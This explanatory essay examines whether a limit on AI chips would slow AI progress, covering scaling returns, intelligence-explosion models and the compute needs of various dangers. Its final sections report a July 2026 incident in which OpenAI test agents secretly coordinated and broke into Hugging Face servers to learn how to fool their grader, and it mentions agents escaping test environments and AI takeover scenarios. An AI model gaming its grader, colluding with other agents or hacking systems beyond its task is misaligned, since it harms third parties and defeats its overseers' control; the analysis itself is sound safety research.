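*H* rises from 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step to 693 steps at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would barely show on a test of single steps, lets the model complete tasks about ten times longer.

Real models don't make mistakes at a constant rate, so Sinha and colleagues also ran an experiment. They gave models a dictionary of common words, each with a number. In each turn, the model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best of them, with 32 billion weights, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, and the benefit showed no sign of shrinking with size, though the researchers compared at most four sizes of each model.

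They also found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier mistakes. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering did.

The length of tasks that models can complete is also growing rapidly on more realistic work. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it found that this length had doubled about every three months since 2024, though later estimates by other organisations are closer to four months. In May 2026, METR estimated the length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure. Doubling every four months is an eightfold increase each year, compared with fivefold yearly growth in training compute. Better algorithms and longer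 reasoning account for some of the increase in task length.

A long task horizon can be a misleading measure of general ability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) compares the horizon to an engineer's measure of how long a machine runs between failures. A model that was perfectly reliable at METR's tasks would have an infinite horizon, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

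### Longer thinking

Developers can also spend more compute on each answer by letting a finished model reason at length. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model in 2024, it published a chart showing that accuracy on a mathematics competition rose by a roughly equal amount each time the compute for thinking grew by the same multiple. This resembles the pattern in training, but *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) says researchers have not yet agreed on a formula for the gains from longer reasoning.

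More computing power can help an AI a great deal on tasks with many steps. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek's V3 couldn't complete even four additions in a single turn without writing out its reasoning. R1, the version trained to reason, completed more than 100, and GPT-5 more than 2,100.

Extra compute helps most when someone can check the answer. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

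*1 − 0.99^n*

which is 63% for 100 attempts and more than 99.99% for 1,000. A computer program that either runs or crashes suits this method well. With a business strategy, the model might produce a brilliant plan on the 80th attempt and have no way to recognise it. Ord makes a similar point about training. Much recent progress has come from rewarding models for answers that a computer can verify, and he thinks performance may level off where no such check exists.

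### Chess and the choice of measure

Chess shows what happens over a much wider range of compute. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and judges the positions they lead to. If each player has ten options at every turn, the program must examine 10,000 positions to look four moves ahead and a million to look six moves ahead. Ten times as much compute therefore lets it look only one move further.

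*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) covers chess programs from 1957 to 2019, a period in which their compute grew about 100 million-fold. Each tenfold increase came with a gain of 242 points in Elo, the standard chess rating, or about 73 points per doubling. In Go, which is much harder for computers, the gain was almost the same, at 246 points per tenfold increase.

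A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect a score per game of

*1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))*

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Doubling the compute therefore turns an even match into one where the stronger program scores about 60%.

Ord points out that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths on that measure gives the odds that one beats the other. The same progress in chess programs has therefore been roughly linear over time in rating points and exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A gain of 242 points multiplies the odds by about four. Having 1,000 times the compute of an otherwise equal rival is worth three such gains, which would make a program a 65 to 1 favourite.

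Even when measured by the odds of winning, the benefit grows only fourfold with ten times the compute. A program with these diminishing returns can still beat an opponent 65 times out of 66.

The gain in rating points shrinks at very high levels of play. rebel13.nl's *Diminishing returns for Stockfish 9* describes matches between two copies of a leading program, one with more time than the other. The benefit of doubling the time falls as both copies get more of it. In 2026, Uri Blass claimed on a chess forum that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, though another member questioned this. Part of the decline comes from the way Elo counts draws. Two nearly perfect players draw most of their games, which brings their expected scores closer together. Participants in the forum thread *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* report a much smaller decline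 when they leave draws out.

By then, chess programs were already far better than people. In 2021 Stockfish was rated 3547, 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's 2882, the highest rating any human has achieved. If other abilities follow the same course, AI could end up far better than any person even if the returns from more computing power diminish to almost nothing.

The returns from more compute also depend on the method. Thompson and colleagues found that ten times the compute improved predictions of protein shapes by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. At that rate, a gain of 27 points would take about 10,000 times the compute. Between 2018 and 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold improved from just under 60 points to 87 on the hardest proteins, largely because its designers replaced the method.

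### Problems that grow faster than computers

Some people think that hard problems will stop AI from gaining much from its extra ability. The technologist Ramez Naam argued that most interesting problems become harder much faster than they become bigger. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With *n* cities, the number of possible trips is

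*(n − 1)! ÷ 2*

where the exclamation mark means multiplying together all the whole numbers up to *n* − 1. For 30 cities this is about 4 × 10^30. Even if the world's January 2026 stock of AI chips could check one trip with each operation, checking them all would take nine years. Adding one more city would raise that to 280 years.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the writer Gwern, lays out the premises of this argument and disputes nearly all of them. Mathematical results about hard problems usually concern methods that must find the exact best answer even in the worst case, which people rarely need in practice. Programmers have found the shortest trip through 85,900 places, and by 2007 they had found a tour of 1.9 million cities that was at most 0.05% longer than the shortest possible one. Computers also beat people at chess and Go, though both games are extremely hard to solve exactly.

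People face the same mathematical limits as machines. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that robots could defeat humanity without solving every hard problem quickly, as long as their imperfect rules of thumb were better than ours.

Approximation doesn't help with some problems, such as breaking strong encryption, where a nearly correct key is useless. If the world's AI chips tested one 128-bit key with every operation, they would need about 700 million years to try them all. The chip industry probably can't deliver enough computing power to overcome this barrier. However, Gwern describes how the US National Security Agency has got around encryption by stealing keys and planting hardware in intercepted computers. An AI could also get around encryption if it were good enough at breaking into computers or deceiving their owners.

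### Chaos and slow experiments

More compute also does little to help predict a chaotic system, because tiny errors in the initial measurements grow exponentially and a computer can't replace measurements that nobody took. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, halving the initial error extends the useful forecast by only two days. At that rate, measurements a thousand times more accurate would add about 20 days. The gain for real weather would be smaller because small disturbances grow faster than large ones.

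Ord says that even a perfect reasoner would be unable to predict some systems, and that people and other agents may be equally hard to predict. But an agent can sometimes control what it can't predict. Gwern cites a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A cyclist can't predict every wobble over the next kilometre, but can correct each one as it comes. This works only if the agent can observe the system and act on it quickly enough.

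Ord also says a perfect reasoner would still need experiments to learn new facts. Faster thinking won't shorten the wait to find out what a drug does to people over five years. An AI could choose better experiments and run many at once, which might save years of wasted effort. The need to wait for experiments would protect people best against dangers that depend on new scientific knowledge, but hardly at all against an AI that makes better use of what people already know.

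### Does intelligence itself have a limit?

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, brings several of these limits together. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, argues that AI may never improve itself at a runaway pace. He says a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess, so speed alone doesn't create intelligence. Improvements may also shrink. If the first improvement adds half of an AI's original intelligence and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the total is

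*1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2*

and the AI never gets beyond twice its original level. Walsh adds that intelligence may have a natural limit and that some problems will defeat any computer. He sees no reason to think people are close to the limit, but also little reason to think it lies far above them.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had earlier made many of the same arguments himself. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that diminishing returns need not lead to a ceiling. The sum

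*1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …*

also adds less at each step, but it eventually passes any number. He also argues that the limits of intelligence may be too far away to matter, and that a superintelligence doesn't have to solve unsolvable problems.

The two sums show only that we can't tell from diminishing returns whether a ceiling exists. They aren't evidence about AI. Yampolskiy's sum takes more than 12,000 steps to pass ten, and growth that slow could in practice be almost as restrictive as a ceiling.

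Walsh also argues only against runaway growth, and he expected AI to exceed human intelligence within 30 or 40 years. A slow climb past human ability is consistent with his argument and could still end in disaster.

Marcus Hutter, who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, examines the limit more formally. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses a measure that he developed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind. It scores an agent by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments:

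*Υ = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × V*

*V* is the agent's expected success in an environment, and *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simple environments count for more. The score lies between zero and one. A theoretical agent called AIXI achieves the highest possible score, but no real computer can run it.

On this measure intelligence has an upper bound, but people could be close to it or far below it. In noughts and crosses, a child can learn to play perfectly, and a superintelligence could only draw with that child. Perfect play also exists in theory in chess, but there programs have become far better than the best people. Hutter doubts that people are near the top of the general scale, though he can't rule it out.

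Hutter also shows that a change of scale can easily make a limit disappear. If *I* is a score with a maximum of one, then 1 ÷ (1 − *I*) has no maximum. A rise from 0.99 to 0.999 looks trivial on the original scale but is a tenfold increase on the new one. Hutter thinks the original scale is usually more natural for chess, but he warns that among very intelligent agents, a tiny difference in score might decide which survives or holds power.

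### How large an advantage has to be

These limits rule out an AI that knows everything and always gets its way. An AI can be dangerous with much less ability, because it only has to outdo the people and institutions trying to stop it. The useful measure is therefore its chance of doing so.

Small advantages can add up over a contest. Gwern's example is the 2016 chess program Komodo, which would score about 94% per game against Carlsen at his best. If that were its chance of winning each game, it would win 99.8% of five-game matches.

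But the real world rarely gives both sides the same pieces. Ord notes that even a perfect player can lose a game that starts unbalanced, and an AI might start with little money, no army and a power supply that people control. A simple betting game shows how ability and resources trade off. Two players stake one coin per round until one of them has all 100 coins. If the weaker side starts with *k* coins and wins each round with probability *p*, its chance of taking everything is

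*(1 − r^k) ÷ (1 − r^100), where r = (1 − p) ÷ p*

If the AI starts with ten coins and has no advantage in skill, it wins the game 10% of the time. If it wins 51% of rounds, its chance of winning the game rises to 34%, and if it wins 55% of rounds, its chance rises to 87%.

Real opponents can refuse to play, join forces or switch off the computer, and they may have AI of their own. An AI that won 55% of rounds might therefore never play enough of them for its skill to matter. Institutions can do more to limit the number of rounds than to change how much an AI gains from more computing power. For example, they can limit what an AI controls and notice early losses.

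Gwern also compares human brains with cat brains. A human brain has about 113 times as many nerve cells as a cat's, and people are probably not 113 times as good at most of the things cats do, yet people control what happens to cats. The comparison is imperfect, since people owe much of their power to language and thousands of years of shared knowledge, but an AI trained on human writing starts with much of that knowledge.

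## Would a fixed stock of chips stop AI from rapidly improving itself?

An AI that could do AI research might raise its own effective compute without new chips. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design better machines, which would lead to an "intelligence explosion". In a software-only intelligence explosion, AI systems improve only the algorithms, and progress keeps accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. If this is possible, a limit on chips gives much less protection, because effective compute could grow a thousandfold within a few years on existing chips.

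People often call this process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR (2026) explains that some use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI, while others reserve it for growth that accelerates or needs no people. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no growth in chips or human staff.

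### More AI researchers on the same chips

Ord sets out the standard model, which comes from the economist Charles Jones's work on innovation. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much work it gets out of a given amount of compute. Efficiency improves at the rate

*progress = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)*

*L* is the amount of research labour and *δ* is the productivity of each researcher. *λ*, which is at most 1, measures how well researchers work in parallel. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles progress. If *λ* is 0.8, doubling them multiplies progress by only 1.74, because some duplicate one another's work. *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If *β* is zero, a constant number of researchers can keep improving efficiency by the same percentage every year. If *β* is higher, each percentage gain takes more work than the last.

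While people do the research, *L* grows only when companies hire. Once AI can do research as well as people, the amount of labour depends on the compute available for running AI researchers, *C*, and on how efficiently they run:

*L = C × A*

Doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Putting this into the first equation gives

*progress = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β) = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)*

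and dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

*growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)*

With *C* fixed, the growth rate rises as *A* rises if *λ* is greater than *β*, and falls if *λ* is smaller.

Suppose that *λ* is 0.8, *β* is 0.4 and the first doubling of efficiency takes a year. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.4, or about 1.32, so the second takes nine months and the tenth takes one month. Ten doublings, which make AI about a thousand times more efficient, take less than four years. If *β* is 1.2 instead, each doubling takes 1.32 times as long as the one before. The tenth takes 12 years, and all ten together take 47 years.

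In the first case, the equation reaches infinity after a little over four years. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen, because some other limit would take effect first. He also points out that the model covers only AI needing less computing power to run. AI systems doing the research could also make their successors more intelligent, so the model may understate how fast progress could be.

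*λ* and *β* are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is enough to show which case applies. If efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, then

*λ ÷ β = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort*

Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year, which gives a ratio of exactly 1, the dividing line between progress that speeds up and progress that slows down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other published estimates, including 0.83 for computer chess and 1.89 for language models, and most of their ranges include 1. We therefore can't tell from the historical record whether progress on a fixed stock of chips would speed up or slow down, even if research needed only labour.

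### Experiments need chips too

Research also needs compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while experiments and other training took the rest. If a million AI researchers had to share today's chips, many of their ideas might go untested.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Good researchers can design experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and discard bad ideas early. But they may still have to test the best ideas on a large scale. Economists measure this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula for the research effort *F* that comes from compute for experiments, *K*, and labour, *L*:

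*F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))*

where *γ* is the weight on compute. If the two weights are equal and *σ* is 0.5, this becomes

*F = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)*

If *K* and *L* both start at 1, *F* is also 1. Ten times the labour raises *F* to 1.82, and a thousand times the labour raises it to 1.998. It can never reach 2, because the term for compute stays at 0.5. If *σ* is 2 instead, a thousand times the labour raises *F* to about 266.

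If *σ* is below 1, a fixed amount of compute caps research effort, however many AI researchers there are, so progress must eventually slow as ideas get harder to find. Whitfill and Wu show that an explosion could then happen only if ideas became easier to find as AI improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because in that case human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI's help.

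However, the upper limit may be high. With equal weights, it is twice the original research effort when *σ* is 0.5 and 512 times when *σ* is 0.9. A shortage of compute for experiments could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow a very large burst of progress.

### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies switch heavily to compute when it becomes cheaper relative to staff, the two are good substitutes. The formula above implies that

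*ln(K/L) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant*

They estimated *σ* at 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. At that value, AI labour could easily make up for a shortage of chips.

But as AI models get larger, researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful about them. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. They estimated *σ* at −0.10. *σ* can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If *σ* is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

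The two versions disagree because they measure the price of compute differently. The first uses the price of a unit of compute, which fell sharply relative to wages. Labour's share of spending also fell, so companies seem to have replaced expensive staff with cheap compute. The second uses the price of an experiment the size of the largest models, which rose relative to wages because those models grew so fast. By this measure, companies spent a growing share of their money on the input that was becoming more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

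The data are too weak to settle the matter. Companies rarely disclose how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second is especially vulnerable, because the assumption means the number of large experiments a company could run never changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu later worked on with Cunningham, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

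The second version is probably closer to the truth for ideas that researchers can test only at full scale. But Barnett's findings suggest that many ideas don't need large experiments. AI might also get better at using small experiments to predict the results of large ones. If it could learn as much from an experiment a thousandth of the size, the same chips could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu assume in their estimates that this skill stays constant.

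### Cheaper researchers and more capable ones

The standard model also assumes that enough weak researchers can do the work of a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. If that assumption were true, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

Tadepalli therefore separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks it can do at all. An explosion needs both to improve quickly. If AI gets cheaper to run without learning new tasks, the remaining human work holds everything up. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can't exceed

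*L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))*

where *L* is now the number of human researchers, *α* is the share of tasks AI can do, and *σ* measures how easily one research task can replace another. With Tadepalli's value of 0.61 for *σ*, unlimited AI labour could multiply research capacity about sixfold if AI could do half the tasks, and about 370-fold if it could do 90% of them.

If AI learns new tasks but still needs as much computing power to run, the same chips have to do more kinds of work. Companies can make better use of their chips for a while, but the number of AI researchers doesn't grow.

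Tadepalli calculates a rate of return for each kind of progress, and both rates must be above 1 for an explosion. For efficiency, he divides the continuous growth rate of AI's efficiency (about 2.5-fold a year) by that of research staff (about 2.4-fold a year) and gets 1.07. For capability, he combines METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete with data on how long such tasks take people, and gets 3.45.

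He ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs, and in 49% of them both rates were above 1. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency improves. Explosions occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

The capability figure looks too high. It implies that each doubling of the task length AI can handle lets it take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. METR found that this length had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, so AI would be taking over roughly 92% of the remaining human work every year. That is hard to believe of companies that have more than doubled their staff each year, although the work people still do may have become more valuable.

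The simulations also leave out the compute needed for experiments, as Tadepalli acknowledges, so they can't show whether a fixed stock of chips would stop an explosion by limiting experiments. If experiments are a serious bottleneck, the true share of explosions should be below 49%.

### The time each improvement takes

Even when progress accelerates, each round of improvement takes time. Ord calls this the generation time and illustrates it with a model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers design faster computers and then run on them. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

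*2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years*

In the model, speed becomes infinite after four years only because the rounds become infinitely short. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen in four years. Ord proves that AI then can't become infinitely fast by any fixed date, however large each improvement is.

He thinks a minimum of this kind is very likely. Improving the way companies train new models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but those improvements would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also includes this delay in its model and notes that part of each gain may be lost before it helps researchers.

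A minimum generation time still allows very fast progress. If each generation takes three months and is 50% more efficient than the last, efficiency grows fivefold a year. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times faster, a decade of progress at the human pace would happen every year. That could be dangerous even without an explosion.

He also expects growth to flatten out eventually, perhaps far below the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network might be much worse than the best possible algorithm of another kind. AI might lack the data to learn some skills, or flaws in the system that began the process might stop the process early.

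Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could end even sooner. Suppose two steps of a training run each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cuts that step's compute to almost nothing, the whole run becomes only about twice as efficient. Progress might also be fast only in work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, and much slower elsewhere.

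### What AI companies have measured

Most of the data behind these models come from a time when people did nearly all AI research. Companies have since begun to publish evidence of how much AI helps them. The table shows measurements that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| Who measured it | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Technical workers' own estimates of how much AI raises their productivity | 1.4- to 2-fold |
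| Anthropic | Productivity gain that staff reported with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4-fold |
| Anthropic | Growth in lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to spring 2026 | About 8-fold |
| OpenAI | Growth in the share of research compute used to run coding models internally, over six months to July 2026 | 100-fold |

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. People can misjudge their own productivity, and more code isn't necessarily better. OpenAI's figure shows that its researchers use AI far more than before, but Cunningham and colleagues think their use still accounts for a small part of research spending.

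Tests of research skills give mixed results. According to company reports that Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI models usually beat people at optimisation problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. But the models fail most complex debugging problems.

Anthropic has also divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI has automated each one. Tadepalli notes that the company has published only the overall shares, so outsiders can't check which tasks AI can do. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI can't yet design and build its own successor without people.

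Anthropic did not find that AI had doubled its overall pace of progress. It estimated that doubling the pace would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research disputes this estimate. It takes the estimate to mean that researchers would have to work about 40 times as fast, and guesses that five times as fast would be enough.

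They disagree largely about how easily labour can replace compute. In the earlier example with equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, 40 times the labour raises research effort 1.95-fold, which is close to Anthropic's estimate. Redwood Research's guess fits an elasticity of about 0.75, at which 40 times the labour raises research effort 3.7-fold. Unlimited labour could raise research effort at most twofold at the lower elasticity and eightfold at the higher one, so both views are consistent with chips setting a limit.

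### What a freeze on chips might do

Cunningham and colleagues estimate from available data whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that tripling the efficiency of algorithms raises the score by about seven points. The next tripling takes three times as much research effort, because ideas get harder to find. To offset this, each additional point has to make AI research about 15% more productive.

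Their rough estimate is 9%, based on how much AI companies say AI helps their engineers. At that rate, seven points would make research about 1.9 times as productive, well short of the threefold increase needed. They conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration now but seems to be getting stronger.

The same figures show what might happen if the world froze both the stock of chips and the number of human researchers. The next table assumes that efficiency is tripling every year when the freeze begins and that progress is proportional to research effort.

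| Gain in research productivity per index point | Gain in efficiency after four years |
|---|---|
| None | 5-fold |
| 9%, the current estimate | 12-fold |
| 15.4%, the exact threshold | 81-fold |
| 20% | The model reaches infinity after three years |

At the current estimate of a 9% gain per point, a freeze would slow progress considerably without stopping it. If the gain were 20%, progress would accelerate explosively instead, and nobody has measured it precisely enough to tell which figure is right. Engineers' productivity is also only a rough guide to research progress, because helping engineers write code faster may do little to speed up research if experiments are the bottleneck. A freeze would also slow progress more if, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, some gains depend on ever larger training runs.

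METR's note, by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ord adds that measurements over a limited period can't show whether progress will eventually explode, because how progress responds to further improvements may change later.

A freeze would also stop AI's earnings from paying for more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates an economy in which AI does all software research and 5% of the research in other fields. Growth became explosive within six years, partly because higher output paid for more research. With the stock of chips fixed, AI companies could still spend their extra income on data and staff, but the AI systems doing their research would have to share the same chips.

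## Which dangers need little computing power, and which need a great deal?

A freeze on chips would do more against some dangers than others, because a single AI could cause some of them, while others would take millions of AIs working for years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders draw this distinction among scenarios in which AI threatens humanity's survival. In some, an AI performs a single exceptional feat that people can't, such as designing a virus that kills nearly everyone. In others, AI does an enormous amount of work that people can already do and gradually takes their place. Cost matters greatly in the second kind of scenario but hardly at all in the first, because the feat has to happen only once.

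Many dangers fall between these extremes. A cyberattack might need hundreds of AIs for a few days, far less than an economy needs. A scenario can also require a lot of compute to train a model but very little to run it. A feat beyond any human might take just one copy of a model, but that model might need more compute to train than any that exists today.

### Training, copies and time

For each scenario, we therefore need to know how much compute it takes to train a good enough model, how many chips it takes to run it, and for how long. Someone who downloads or steals a finished model pays only for

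*running compute = copies × FLOP/s per copy × seconds*

Suppose each copy of an AI needs 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's figure for the brain. One copy working nonstop for a month uses 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, which a single H100 running at full speed could supply. A hundred million copies working 2,000 hours each, about a year in a full-time job, use 7 × 10^29 FLOP, more than all the AI chips of January 2026 could do in a year.

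If nobody interferes, a criminal with a tenth of the chips can do the same work by taking ten times as long. Once defenders notice the attack, the attacker has to work faster, which takes more chips.

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra copies of a model are a poor substitute for a better one. Running many agents in parallel, he says, solves problems faster but helps much less with the hardest ones, where the gains shrink quickly and may stop altogether. He extrapolates from small experiments and would like more of them. Many people also credit a large group of agents with OpenAI's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in the mathematics of fluids, and such a success would be evidence against his argument. If Naam is right, a limit on compute protects against exceptional feats mainly by limiting how good a model anyone can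 train.

### Small models and a trial with novices

Misuse of small models needs the least compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, runs on one gaming graphics card. A company with 1,000 H100s could train a model of that size in about nine days. Specialised scientific models can take even less compute. No plausible wafer shortage would stop people from getting models like these, so the danger depends on how much the models help someone who wants to do harm.

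The best public evidence on this is a laboratory experiment reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the ordinary internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks or which materials to use.

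Hong and colleagues found no significant difference in the main result. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, but this difference could be chance. Pooling the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people less successful or more than doubled their chances.

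AI did seem to help people get further before they failed. The researchers tracked 22 steps within the tasks, and at 21 of them a larger share of the AI group than of the other group got that far. But the models often gave wrong answers when a task needed exact genetic information, and both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the weeks, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, and people who had it became less impressed with it.

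A lack of compute did not hold the participants back. Those in the AI group averaged 23 prompts a day each, or about 69,000 in total over the 39 sessions. If each answer took 5,000 tokens and each token took as much compute as one of GPT-5's, the total was between 3 × 10^19 and 2 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 running at a tenth of its rated speed could do that in four to 24 days.

The trial is reassuring about what novices could do with the models of mid-2025. It is weaker evidence about newer models, or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skills the participants lacked. If a later model gives novices substantial help, a limit on chips won't take that help away, because one chip can serve dozens of people and open models reach the level of the leading ones within about a year.

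### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents to test how well its models could break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and gained access to some of its servers.

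No one had told them to do this. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the program that graded them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked. OpenAI says in its technical report that an unreleased research model was responsible for much of the activity, and that the company had turned off some safeguards to measure its models' full abilities.

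The attack needed a tiny part of the world's computing power. Li and Bye's estimates imply that one H100-equivalent can run between 0.3 and 1.7 agents on a leading model, so 700 agents need about 400 to 2,300 H100-equivalents. The chips that existed in January 2026 could have run between 4.5 million and 25 million such agents, and the 700 in the attack were at most one in 6,000 of that number.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), from the personal blog 01.me, gives a lower figure for the world's capacity of 6.8 million AI workers with a 40-hour week, or about 1.6 million agents running nonstop. The attack's 700 agents would be one in 2,300 of those. OpenAI's unreleased model may have needed more computing power than the models behind these estimates, but even with ten times as much per agent, the attack would have used less than half a per cent of the world's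 capacity.

Renting the chips for three days, at $2.50 an hour for each H100, would have cost between $70,000 and $400,000, which a criminal gang could afford. The gang would have found it much harder to get the model. OpenAI has not published how much computing power it used to train the model.

The large number of agents probably helped. Individual agents made the main discoveries, and hundreds of others then followed them up. If each agent had a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way in, 700 agents working separately would have a 50% chance of at least one success. Sharing discoveries should raise that chance. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even with much more time. However, they find it hard to tell how much of the coordination was useful and how much was a distraction.

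The large number of agents also made the attack fast. With 70 agents, the same work might have taken three or four weeks instead of a few days, and Hugging Face would have had more time to notice the agents and shut them out. A chip shortage could therefore make attacks like this slower and easier to stop, but only if attackers couldn't rent even a few hundred chips.

### Persuasion on a mass scale

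A campaign to influence public opinion needs about as much compute as the July attack. If an AI wrote 1,000 tokens a day to each of 100 million people, enough for a short personal conversation with each, it would write 100 billion tokens a day. Epoch AI estimates that in October 2025, OpenAI's chips for running models could produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. The campaign would therefore need between 0.1% and 1% of those chips, or roughly 500 to 5,000 H100-equivalents, and fewer if it used a smaller model.

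The models of 2025 could already write fluent messages in many languages, so a propagandist might not need a larger training run than past ones. Getting people to read and believe the messages is harder. Social media companies can remove fake accounts, and people learn to distrust strangers who want to talk about politics. A limit on chips would do little to prevent AI propaganda unless it were very tight.

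### Spreading to other computers

The July agents broke into other companies' computers, but their models still ran on chips that OpenAI controlled. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents' runs ended, for reasons the investigators don't know. These included the runs of all the main coordinators that the investigators had identified, and the attack soon weakened. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee that groups of agents won't escape their testing environments. If agents escape but their model still runs on chips the company controls, the company can stop them by stopping the model.

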